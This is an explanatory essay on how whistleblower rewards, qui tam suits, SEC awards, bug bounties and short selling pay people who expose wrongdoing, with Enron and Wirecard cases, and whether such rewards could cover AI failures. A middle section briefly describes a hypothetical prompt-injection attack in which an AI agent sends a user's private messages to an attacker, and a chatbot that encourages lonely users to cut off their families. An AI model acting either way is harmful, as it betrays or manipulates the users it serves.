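# Financial rewards for exposing wrongdoing and their absence for AI failures

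## Why exposing wrongdoing rarely pays, and how law and markets have made it pay

People who expose corporate wrongdoing can sometimes earn money from it. An investor can bet that a company's shares will fall when the wrongdoing becomes public. In the United States, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep part of the proceeds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the country's financial markets, pays for tips that lead to large penalties. Software companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. These arrangements developed around accounting fraud, false billing and security holes. Only some failures of artificial intelligence (AI) resemble those problems, and it is far from clear that anyone would pay people to find and document AI failures.

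An AI failure is harmful, unsafe or misrepresented behaviour of an AI system, or a breach of duty by the company that developed it. The finder is whoever discovers and documents the failure, whether inside or outside the company.

### What the finder stands to gain and lose

The basic difficulty is that the burdens and benefits of exposing wrongdoing fall on different people. Sawyer (2014), in *The Partnership Called Whistleblowing*, lists who benefits when an employee reports wrongdoing. Honest colleagues see right done without sacrificing anything, the regulator gets information without facing consequences for failing to gather it, and the journalist gets an article. The employee bears nearly all of the burden. Economists call this free riding, and Sawyer considers it as serious a problem for whistleblowers as retaliation.

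An employee often learns of a fraud in the course of ordinary work but risks losing their job by exposing it. An outsider does not run that risk but has to search for the fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) compares that search, for a short seller or a securities regulator, to looking for "a needle in a haystack".

One formula holds the whole calculation:

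expected gain = p × s × F − c − L

Here p is the chance that the claim succeeds, F is the amount recovered from the wrongdoer, and s is the finder's share of it. The cost of finding and proving the wrong is c, and L is the finder's personal loss, mostly in pay and career. The finder bears c and L whether or not the claim succeeds.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer learns that their employer has been overcharging a public body. A successful claim would recover $10 million, of which the engineer would receive 20%, and the chance of success is one in ten. The expected reward is 0.10 × 0.20 × $10 million, or $200,000. Legal advice and gathering documents would cost $30,000, and the engineer expects to lose $150,000 in earnings, which leaves an expected gain of only $20,000. Without a reward, the engineer would expect to lose $180,000 however good the evidence.

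With the same numbers, the claim is worth bringing only if p exceeds (c + L) ÷ (s × F), which is 9%. If the chance of success drops from 10% to 5%, the small expected gain becomes an expected loss of $80,000. Delay can also turn the gain into a loss. If the money arrives after eight years and the engineer discounts the future at 5% a year, the expected reward of $200,000 is worth about $135,000 today, and the claim has an expected loss of about $45,000. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) argues that an insider is unlikely to risk a career for a reward that might take a decade of uncertainty to arrive.

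Much of p lies outside the finder's control. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) argues that no rational person would report to an agency that cannot or will not investigate, or where the culprits will escape punishment anyway. Some people would still report for moral reasons, it argues, but most would not. The formula leaves out conscience, so it is better at explaining why few people come forward than why a particular person did.

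*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, provides real figures for L. It studied up to 1,168 people who had filed suits against companies accused of defrauding the US government. In more than a third of cases, the employees reported that the firm had fired them, and in only 21% did the firm not retaliate at all. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' annual income was between 7.3% and 8.6% lower than that of similar people who had held similar positions at the same firms, a gap of $5,500 to $6,500. But they could expect to receive about $140,000, more than twenty years' worth of the larger gap.

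That is a less ruinous picture than the usual stories about whistleblowers suggest, but incomes were estimated only roughly, from the median income of the neighbourhoods where people lived. Rank-and-file employees also bore most of the loss, while middle and senior managers bore little. And everyone in the sample had chosen to sue, so the data presumably leave out people who kept quiet because they expected to lose far more.

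Rewards work by raising s, but *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) explains why raising it until enough people come forward fails beyond a certain point. In the model, an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee, who would lose something by reporting the violation, decides whether to report it. The employee can also make a false report, which has some chance of succeeding. The more the employee would lose by reporting, the larger the reward has to be, or reports stop and the employer no longer fears them. But when the employee would lose a great deal, society does better to offer no reward and tolerate the violation.

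The risk of false reports has a similar effect, because an employer who may be falsely accused anyway gains less from obeying the law. To deter violations, the reward must rise so that real ones are more likely to come to light. Past some level of risk, though, a reward large enough to deter would mostly attract false reports, and the best reward is again zero. Where false reports are unlikely to succeed, Givati finds that rewards are better than hiring investigators, because a reward only moves money from one person to another, while an investigation uses up an investigator's time.

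A reward therefore requires someone who can tell true claims from false ones. Existing arrangements differ mainly in who makes that judgment, where the money comes from and what must happen before anyone is paid.

### Four ways of paying the finder

Short selling is the oldest way markets reward exposing wrongdoing, and it requires no official. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. In the example given in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, an investor borrows and sells a share at $60, buys it back at $40 and keeps the $20 difference, minus costs. If the price rises to $80 instead, the investor loses $20, and the possible loss is unlimited because a share price has no upper limit. The profit comes at the expense of investors who bought at the higher price. A fall in the price triggers it, and other investors judge the finder's evidence when they decide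 whether to sell. People who doubted the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, could make money this way. In the formula, the fall in price multiplied by the number of shares sold short replaces s × F. A short seller's earnings therefore depend on the size of the bet, so someone with excellent evidence but little capital earns little.

In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf. The main American statute is the False Claims Act, which dates from 1863. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the damage, plus penalties, and the relator typically receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Because damages are tripled, a $1 million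 overcharge can lead to a $3 million recovery, which would give a relator with a 20% share $600,000. The reward comes out of the money the defendant pays in a settlement or judgment. Either the government or the relator can pursue the case, and a court decides it if the two sides do not settle. Relators filed 1,297 such suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, more than in any previous year. Qui tam suits, including ones filed in earlier years, accounted for over $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion that the government won or settled for that year.

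With an agency award, the finder hands over information and a public agency investigates and sues. The best-known programme is the SEC's. According to its *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The information must be original, meaning it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the agency did not already have it. The whistleblower need not work for the company, but an outsider who studies public documents can qualify only by showing something that is not apparent on their face. The Commission alone decides who is eligible and what percentage they get. Awards come from a fund that Congress set up, which the SEC says consists entirely of sanctions paid by people and companies that broke securities law.

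Grunewald describes one of the larger cases. Insiders told the SEC that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had withdrawn billions of dollars of customers' money to use in its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016 to settle, and two years later three anonymous whistleblowers shared $83 million, exactly 20% of the settlement. They did not have to bring a case themselves, which kept c down, but they depended on the SEC to act. A relator can continue a suit alone, whereas a tipster has no claim to an award if the SEC sets the information aside.

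The last of the four, the bug bounty, is a private arrangement. A company publishes a list of the flaws it will pay for, known as the scope, and pays outsiders who report one. The company writes the rules and checks the reports itself. Nobody has to prove wrongdoing, and the size of the payment does not depend on any fine. When OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, opened a bounty for safety problems in March, it let only its own staff sort the reports. L should be small for a finder who follows the rules, since the company has invited the search. The weakness is that the company judges claims that embarrass it and that it would have to pay.

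### Three kinds of AI failure

How well these rewards fit AI failures depends on whether the failure is (a) a false statement or a breach of law, (b) a technical flaw that the developer has agreed to pay people for reporting, or (c) harmful behaviour that breaks no rule and qualifies for no bounty.

The shopping app Nate is an example of (a). Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI completed online purchases without human help, and claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. US prosecutors and the SEC allege that contractors in a Philippine call centre, and later also in Romania, placed the orders by hand. According to the indictment, the true rate of automation was "effectively zero percent" (Fortune, 2025). Lawyers use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims to investors or customers about a company's use of AI. Saniger has pleaded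 not guilty, and the criminal case was still at the pretrial stage in June 2026, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The news site The Information had questioned Nate's use of AI in 2022, almost three years before the charges.

The falsehood can concern the company's business rather than the AI itself. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) announced settled charges, filed in August 2026, against a Miami start-up and its founder for allegedly misstating projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. The alleged breach of duty was the developer's, and the charges did not depend on how well the software worked.

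For (b), a hypothetical AI agent reads web pages and handles email for its user. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent treats them as commands and sends the user's private messages to the attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI's bounty covers it if the attack works at least half of the time. The agent's behaviour may break no law, and OpenAI may have made no false claim about it, but the finder can earn a fee because the company chose to include the flaw in its bounty.

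An example of (c) is a chatbot that, over long conversations, encourages lonely users to cut themselves off from their families, when no statute forbids this and the developer never promised otherwise. A researcher might need hundreds of conversations to show that the pattern is real, so c is high. With no fine and no fee, s × F is zero, and the expected gain is −c − L. Better evidence would raise p but not the expected gain, because p is multiplied by zero.

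Bounties, as companies now write them, seldom fill this gap. Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and alignment issues (where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants users to report these problems, and content problems such as invented facts, through the product's feedback button without a reward, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. This makes some sense, because a company can check a report of a security hole and the hole usually has a definite fix, while a tendency that shows up across thousands of conversations may be impossible to verify and have no definite fix.

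A failure can move from one kind to another. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but occasionally runs private campaigns that pay for some of them, such as those that might get a model to give dangerous biological information. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete remedy. A legislature could move the lonely users' chatbot into (a) by outlawing what it does, and the developer could do the same by assuring investors that the chatbot doesn't do it. Until then, short selling is the only one of the four mechanisms that could pay the person who finds the failure, because it requires neither a broken rule nor the developer's consent. It does require publicly traded shares and investors who care enough to sell them.

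So for each kind of failure, we need to know which mechanism, if any, would pay the person who found it, what proof they would need, and whether the payment would cover c and L.

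## How short sellers profited from doubting Enron and Wirecard

A short seller must risk money before profiting from a discovery, and may have to keep it at risk for years. Enron went bankrupt about thirteen months after a well-known short seller first bet against it. Wirecard survived for more than four years after an anonymous report accused it of serious crimes, and anyone who bet against it when the report appeared could have lost several times their stake before it collapsed.

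### How a short sale works

Suppose an investor concludes that a company's accounts are false and that its shares, which trade at $80, will soon be worth almost nothing. The investor's broker borrows 1,000 of the shares, typically from another customer or a long-term fund. The investor sells them for $80,000, which the broker keeps as security for the shares owed. US rules also require a deposit of half the sale value, so the investor adds $40,000. The account now holds $120,000, and the investor owes 1,000 shares.

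The investor pays a fee for as long as the loan lasts, charged as a yearly percentage of the shares' market value. The fee is usually small for a large company with plenty of shares to lend, but can become very large when many people want to bet against the same small company. The investor also has to pass on any dividend to the lender. Most loans have no fixed end, so the lender can ask for the shares back at any time. If the broker cannot find replacements, the investor has to buy shares at the current market price, whatever it is.

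For N shares sold at price P₀ and bought back at price P₁, the result is:

profit = N × (P₀ − P₁) − fees − dividends

If the price falls to $4 after a year, the investor buys the shares back for $4,000 and gains $76,000. Borrowing the shares costs $1,500, given a fee of 3% and an average price of $50 over the year. The investor therefore earns $74,500 on a deposit of $40,000.

The investor can still lose money if the price doubles before it collapses. US brokerage rules require the account to hold at least 130% of the current value of the borrowed shares, and many brokers ask for more. Once the price passes about $92, a rise of only 15%, the $120,000 is no longer enough and the broker demands more money. At $160 the account must hold $208,000, so the investor has to find another $88,000. An investor who has it can wait, and still makes the $76,000 (minus higher fees) when the shares reach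 $4. If the money runs out at $160, the broker buys the shares back, and the investor loses $80,000, twice the original deposit, and gains nothing from the later collapse.

This is why short sellers so often publish what they find. US securities law doesn't require them to reveal their positions, and staying silent would spare them a lot of trouble, but the price falls sooner if other investors believe the evidence and sell. Appel and Fos (2023), in *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds*, give the example of Lakewood Capital. At an investment conference in 2015, it announced that it was shorting Universal Insurance Holdings and alleged that the insurer lacked sufficient reserves. The shares fell nearly 30% the next day. A fall of that size would bring in $24,000 overnight on the position above. Earlier research that Appel and Fos cite suggests that individuals and small research firms publish mainly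 because they lack the capital to hold a large bet for long.

### Enron: a bet made from public filings

James Chanos runs Kynikos Associates, a New York firm that specialises in short selling and managed over $1 billion when Enron collapsed. He explained the firm's bet against Enron to Congress in February 2002, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse* (2002). The firm's investment staff worked from publicly available documents. None of them was a lawyer or a certified accountant, and none had dealt with Enron directly.

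Chanos began looking into Enron in October 2000, after a friend pointed him to an article by Jonathan Weil in the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal about how large energy traders kept their accounts. Enron and its rivals used "gain-on-sale" accounting, which let a company estimate all the future profits from a long-term trade and report their present value immediately.

In a hypothetical case, a trader signs a ten-year deal that should earn $10 million a year. Discounted at 10% a year, those profits are worth about $61 million today, and the company reports the whole sum at once. If energy prices then move and the deal looks likely to earn only $5 million a year, the company has to subtract about $31 million from its earnings. It may be tempted to hide the loss by signing a larger deal and reporting that deal's future profits too. Chanos had seen other companies do this and told the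 committee that they found it hard to stop.

Kynikos then read Enron's annual report for 1999. Even with such flattering accounting, Enron earned only about 7% before tax on the capital it used. Chanos estimated that this capital cost Enron more than that, probably about 9%. On those figures, Enron was losing about $2 in economic terms on every $100 invested while it reported profits. Chanos called this mismatch the cornerstone of Kynikos's view of Enron, and the firm began selling Enron's shares short in November 2000.

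There were other warning signs. Enron's footnotes described deals with "related parties", entities that one of its executives ran and that seemed to exist to trade with Enron. Chanos's team read the footnotes repeatedly but could not work out how the deals affected Enron's finances. Senior executives were selling large amounts of their Enron stock. Enron was also telling analysts that its business trading telecommunications capacity might be worth $20 to $30 a share, even though a glut had already caused the share prices of other companies in that industry to collapse.

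Kynikos did not find out how Enron's fraud worked. The fraud centered on the related-party deals, which the committee's chairman, Billy Tauzin, said had inflated Enron's reported earnings by more than $1 billion between 1999 and 2001. Chanos knew only that the deals looked odd. A prosecutor could have done little with that, and an agency that pays only for successful cases would have had no reason to pay him. It was enough for a short sale, because with such poor returns Enron would have been overpriced even if it had been honest.

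Kynikos also tried to persuade others, and from January 2001 it invited Wall Street analysts to its offices to discuss Enron. Several conceded that they could not analyse the company and simply trusted it. Chanos attributed this to the fees Enron was paying their employers. In February he presented the case against Enron at Kynikos's annual conference for short sellers, after which the number of Enron shares sold short began to rise. When Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned in August 2001 for "personal reasons", Kynikos increased its short position.

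In October 2001 Enron announced a large quarterly loss, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Its shares had traded at around $90 in August 2000 and were worth less than $1 by then. The price never came close to doubling after Kynikos placed its bet, so the firm did not face the problem in the worked example. Kynikos also managed large sums for other people and could have met some calls for collateral.

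Short sellers deserve only part of the credit for exposing Enron. Weil's article gave Chanos the idea. Bethany McLean asked in Fortune in March 2001 whether Enron was overpriced, and that autumn Wall Street Journal reporters exposed details of the partnerships. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001 that the company's accounting could destroy it. She was the witness at a second hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002). Watkins knew far more about the related-party deals than Chanos did but had no comparable way to profit from that knowledge. The SEC's present award programme did not yet exist, and an insider who sells shares on confidential information risks prosecution.

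In the study of corporate fraud discussed in the previous section, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that no single group dominated detection, and that employees, the media and industry regulators all played important parts. Chanos, himself a short seller, told Congress that short sellers or financial journalists had unmasked almost every major American fraud of the previous decade. Official supervision of Enron had certainly been weak, though. Tauzin said the SEC had made no meaningful review of the company's disclosures from 1997 through 2001.

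According to Chanos, traders were saying by the summer of 2001 that a lower share price could itself leave Enron short of cash, because of terms in its agreements with the partnerships. Short sellers may therefore have helped to cause the collapse they were predicting. Enron had created this weakness itself, but a false report could do similar damage to a sound company that depends on market confidence, such as a bank.

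### Wirecard: right too early

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for online merchants. Critics had questioned its accounts as early as 2008, and Dan McCrum of the Financial Times began publishing doubts about them in 2015. On 24 February 2016 an unknown group called Zatarra Research & Investigations released a 101-page report that accused Wirecard's executives of money laundering and of helping to process payments for illegal online gambling. The short sellers Fraser Perring and Matthew Earl had written the report, though this became public only later. Wirecard's shares fell by more than a fifth at one point that day. The company denied the accusations, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, looked into whether Zatarra had manipulated the market.

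The shares, which had cost roughly €40 before the report, recovered and passed €190 in September 2018, when Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Someone who sold 1,000 shares short at €40 would have been down €150,000 by then. Under the American collateral rules described above, they would have needed about €207,000 of their own money in the account to keep open a bet that could never earn more than €40,000. Zatarra could still profit from the fall on the day of publication, but only by closing its position quickly.

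The most damaging evidence against Wirecard came from Pav Gill, a lawyer in its Singapore office. In 2018 he learned of suspicions that colleagues were forging contracts and moving money in circles to create false sales. An outside law firm began to investigate, but headquarters took control of the inquiry, and Wirecard pushed Gill out later that year. He had kept copies of documents, and his mother helped him get them to journalists. The Financial Times published the first story based on them on 30 January 2019, and Wirecard's shares lost about 40% of their value in just over a week.

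Nobody paid Gill for this. Investors who were already short made large gains from documents that he had risked his career to preserve. An employee cannot lawfully place such a bet in either Germany or the United States.

BaFin responded on 18 February 2019 by banning investors from opening new short positions in Wirecard or enlarging old ones until 18 April. It had never before imposed such a ban to protect a single company's shares. BaFin argued that the attacks on Wirecard threatened confidence in the German market as a whole, and ESMA, the European Union's markets authority, supported the ban. The share price jumped, and short sellers reportedly lost $450 million on paper in two days.

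BaFin had some reason to suspect manipulation. Short positions had grown before damaging articles appeared, and Wirecard had suffered similar attacks in 2008 and 2016. Munich prosecutors had also passed on Wirecard's claim that it was being blackmailed. But heavy short selling before bad news is consistent with either manipulation or short sellers correctly spotting a fraud, and BaFin treated it mainly as a sign of manipulation. By imposing its ban, BaFin also in effect told ordinary investors that it believed the company. In April 2019 it filed a criminal complaint that named short sellers and two Financial Times journalists, McCrum and Stefania Palma, as suspects in market manipulation.

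The newspaper kept publishing, and in October 2019 it printed documents suggesting that Wirecard had invented customers and profits at its units in Dubai and Dublin. Wirecard hired the accountants KPMG for a special audit to clear its name, but in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify large parts of the business. On 18 June Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because €1.9 billion in cash, supposedly held in Philippine bank accounts, was missing. Wirecard conceded four days later that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency on 25 June. Over eight days the shares fell from more than €100 to less than €5.

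Those eight days produced nearly all the profit for many of the short sellers. The shares traded at around €100 when BaFin imposed its ban, rose to more than €150, and were back to slightly above €100 on 17 June 2020. An investor who was short throughout those sixteen months would have paid fees and met demands for collateral without making a profit until the very end. The allegation that brought Wirecard down, that it had reported imaginary cash in imaginary accounts, was quite different from Zatarra's main charges four years earlier. Short sellers who bet that something was badly wrong made money whether or not they had correctly identified the problem.

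Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of the two journalists in September 2020. BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, called the affair a disaster, and the German government removed him in early 2021.

The finder's personal loss, L in the first section's formula, took unfamiliar forms. Private investigators watched Earl's home, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2020 that hackers for hire had targeted short sellers and journalists investigating Wirecard. Citizen Lab did not establish who had hired them. Short sellers have faced hostility outside Germany too. Appel and Fos mention that people threatened short sellers of GameStop, an American video game retailer, with violence in early 2021, and that Congress called them to testify.

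### Do short sellers usually spot fraud before others?

Two famous successes are weak evidence about short sellers in general, because short sellers' mistaken attacks on companies rarely become famous. Researchers have studied the question both by looking back at who was betting against companies in known fraud cases and by tracking what happened after public accusations.

In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, Karpoff and Lou (2010) measured short interest, the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back, in companies that had misrepresented their financial statements. Because some companies attract more short selling for innocent reasons, the study used *abnormal* short interest, the part that a company's ordinary characteristics would not predict. It rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose more when the misconduct was severe.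 Misconduct was discovered sooner when short selling was heavier. Short selling also kept the share price from rising as far as it otherwise would have before the misconduct was revealed, so some buyers overpaid by less.

The nineteen months fit Enron's history quite well. A short seller may have to pay for borrowed shares for that long before the truth comes out. Still, such a study includes only companies whose misconduct someone eventually exposed, so it cannot show how often short sellers missed frauds that nobody found.

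A heavily shorted company can still be more likely to be honest than fraudulent. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies are misstating their accounts, and that investors have heavily shorted half of those 20 and a tenth of the honest companies. That makes 10 dishonest and 98 honest targets. Short sellers are five times as likely to target a dishonest company as an honest one, but only about 9% of their targets are dishonest. A regulator could sensibly use short interest to decide where to look first, but it would be poor evidence in court.

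Appel and Fos searched news archives and a commercial database for short campaigns, in which a hedge fund publicly announces that it is betting against a company and explains why. They found 323 campaigns by 53 funds between 1996 and 2019, with fewer than five a year before 2009 and 45 in 2015. Some funds argued only that a share was overpriced, while others alleged fraud, bad accounting, a defective product or a flawed business model.

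They then compared each target's share price with the price expected from general market movements. Between twenty trading days before the announcement and twenty days after it, targets did 7% worse than expected. After a hundred days the average shortfall had grown to 10%, whereas the shares should have recovered if the campaigns had been false alarms. The average fall was 8% when a fund identified a particular problem, but 3% when it only called a share overvalued or disclosed its position.

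Appel and Fos also found that later events, such as a regulator's fine for the alleged misconduct, confirmed the allegations in 34% of campaigns. Another study they cite, by Antonis Kartapanis, looked specifically at short sellers' allegations of fraud and found that about 30% were later confirmed.

The other two-thirds of the allegations were not necessarily wrong, because some could never have been confirmed. No court rules on whether a share is overpriced, and a company can settle without admitting anything. The success rate was higher where the allegations were easier to verify. Targets were also more likely than similar companies to dismiss their chief executive, face lawsuits and go bankrupt. The public attack may itself have caused some of these troubles by frightening lenders and encouraging lawyers. The study cannot entirely separate the harm a fund's campaign did from the fund's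 skill in choosing bad companies, and its authors acknowledge that both may have contributed.

All of these funds campaigned under their own names and could lose clients if they became known for false accusations. Anonymous writers risk less. Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies published on the investment website Seeking Alpha between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell and then rebounded sharply, and options trading suggested that some of the writers had profited from both movements. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at over $20 billion. Zatarra's report was the same kind of anonymous attack, which helps explain why it was easy to dismiss even though the company it attacked was a fraud.

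### False alarms and the case against Andrew Left

A dishonest short seller can profit from even a brief fall in the price. They can borrow shares and sell them, publish an alarming report, and buy the shares back the same afternoon, before the company has finished its rebuttal. Critics call this "short and distort". It worries regulators because a false report earns money as quickly as a true one, while harming investors who sold in a panic at the bottom.

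Defenders of short selling reply that shareholders, who far outnumber short sellers, have the same incentive to lie in the other direction. Executives who want to sell their stock, banks that want a company's business and promoters on social media all gain from unwarranted optimism. Defenders can also cite the lasting price falls that Appel and Fos measured. On that evidence, the typical named campaign by a hedge fund is not a hoax, but the evidence is little help in judging individuals with a large online following and no outside clients.

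Andrew Left published opinions on companies under the name Citron Research and often appeared on business television. In July 2024, federal prosecutors charged him with a securities fraud scheme, 17 further counts of securities fraud and one count of lying to investigators, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left*. The jury had 17 counts to decide when it returned its verdict on 1 June 2026. It convicted Left of the scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on the other four, all of which concerned trades in particular companies.

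*Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, describes how Citron's founder, Andrew Left, took positions in companies shortly before publishing about them, often with cheap options that expired the same day. He also placed orders in advance to close those positions at prices far from the targets Citron was about to announce. Prosecutors put the profits at $21 million or more between March 2018 and October 2023.

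Their main example is a bet that a share price would rise. In November 2018 Left bought options on the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced on Twitter that Citron was buying. Nvidia was trading at about $144, and the tweet predicted it would reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later, with the shares at $150 to $151, Left sold the entire position held before the tweet for a profit of at least $960,000. Nvidia closed at $154 that day and fell back to $144 the next, so a follower who bought at the close lost more than 6% in a day.

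The tweet may well have been right about Nvidia. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, the government's case did not depend on Left's research being untrue, and regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticised. The deception concerned his own trading. Prosecutors described another instance in which Left called a company a fraud on television and claimed to have closed only a small part of his position, when he had already closed most of it that day. After the verdict, Left said "there were no false statements", according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*.

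The verdict matters to honest finders because a quick exit is also the safest way to profit from an accurate report. In the worked example, the investor who buys back after the first fall of 30% gives up most of the possible profit but avoids the risk of the share price doubling. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that short sellers would now fear prosecution for publishing negative research and exiting quickly, and that the verdict would scare them into silence (*Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*).

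That seems too strong if disclosing the planned exit is enough. Muddy Waters, another well-known short-selling firm, used to warn readers that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position once a report came out. It has since added the words "possibly all", according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. The addition may reduce the author's profit, since readers who know the author is about to buy back shares may be slower to sell. No court has yet decided how much protection such a warning gives.

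Left's conviction could still be thrown out. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the defence asked for a mistrial after jurors filled in an outdated form and also found Left guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was never part of the trial. A separate request for a new trial concerns a prosecution witness, the finance chief of Grand Canyon Education, a company Left had criticised. The witness has since been drawn into an investigation of suspicious trading in the company's stock, though nobody has publicly accused him of wrongdoing. Jenkins's *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects* reports that the defence calls him the only witness who tied Left to outright false statements. The court scheduled argument on the new trial request for 1 December 2026 and sentencing for 8 December. Left faces up to 25 years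 in prison.

In January 2025, Nathan Anderson announced that he would close Hindenburg Research, the best-known short-selling firm, which he had founded. He cited the intensity of the work and said that no particular threat had prompted the decision, so the closure is weak evidence that prosecutors were driving short sellers out. By Anderson's count, regulators had charged nearly 100 people at least partly because of the firm's research. Some of its reports are still having effects. Jenkins notes that in November 2026 the server maker Super Micro Computer acknowledged an SEC subpoena about matters that Hindenburg had raised in August 2024.

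Hindenburg also disclosed in unusual detail what it earned from one of its largest investigations. In January 2023, after two years of work, it accused the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, of stock manipulation and accounting fraud. Adani denied the allegations, and its companies lost more than $100 billion in market value within weeks. Hindenburg later said it had made about $4.1 million through an investor who bet against Adani, and about $31,000 from its own position in Adani's bonds. Those earnings were roughly four cents for every $1,000 of market value lost, before research and legal costs, and Hindenburg said only that it might do better than break even.

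## Whether an investor can profit from exposing an AI failure

An investor can profit from an AI failure the way short sellers profited from Enron only if there are shares to short, the investor has evidence that other investors lack, and the failure lowers the share price before borrowing fees use up the gain. Until 2026, several of the leading AI developers had no publicly traded shares.

### Which developers an investor can bet against

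Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) valued it at over $1.3 trillion, and AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) valued it at $1.5 trillion. Within days, the fund company Leverage Shares by Themes was advertising ways to bet against Anthropic. Its *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026) lists short selling, put options (contracts that gain value when a share price falls) and its own inverse funds, which aim to rise when Anthropic's shares fall.

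xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, merged into Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Anyone betting against Grok therefore has to bet against rockets and satellites too.

OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking private funding at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

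OpenAI's absence matters a good deal. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm between 2016 and September 2026. OpenAI was linked to more of them than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. In 6,771 of the incidents, no SEC-registered company had provided or deployed the system, though Anthropic had not yet listed when the count ended.

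An investor could bet against OpenAI indirectly through Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025. If OpenAI were worth $1.25 trillion and a failure cut its value by 5%, Microsoft's share of the loss would be about $17 billion. That is less than 0.6% of Microsoft's value, assuming Microsoft is worth $3 trillion.

### How small one failure is

Alphabet, the parent of Google, was worth about $4 trillion in early 2026. For an AI failure to lower its share price by 1%, investors would have to expect the failure to cost the company about $40 billion. Even the largest fine under the EU's AI Act, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, would be about $28 billion on Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $400 billion, or 0.7% of the company's value.

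A finder who spent $100,000 documenting a failure and expects a 1% fall in the company's share price would need a short position of $10 million to recover that cost. US rules would require a deposit of $5 million. If the expected fall is 30%, a position of about $333,000 is enough.

Borrowing fees matter more when the expected fall is small. At 3% a year, four months of fees would use up a gain of 1%. At 30% a year, which lenders can charge when shares are scarce, twelve days of fees would do the same. Newly listed shares are often scarce because early shareholders typically agree not to sell for some months (the lock-up). *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reports that short selling of Anthropic has nonetheless been rising. The sellers may simply expect early shareholders to sell many shares when the lock-up ends, without knowing of any flaw in Claude.

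Ordinary market movements can also be much larger than the effect of a failure on a company's share price. Anthropic's shares fell more than 10% on their second day of trading, during a wider sell-off of AI shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). A short seller with sound evidence of a flaw that would lower the share price by 1% could gain or lose ten times as much for unrelated reasons.

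The largest recent fall to follow a short report on an AI company is also hard to attribute to the report alone. On 19 November 2026 the short-selling firm Hunterbrook alleged that a blacklisted Chinese server maker had kept using firmware from the chipmaker AMD, and AMD's shares fell 7.72% that day. Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, notes that investors were also selling AMD shares to buy Anthropic shares, and that the market as a whole had started to fall. According to Faisal (2026), in *AMD Shares Plunge 8% After Short Seller Says Its Firmware Kept Reaching*, AMD rejects the claims and Hunterbrook concedes that it cannot prove an export violation.

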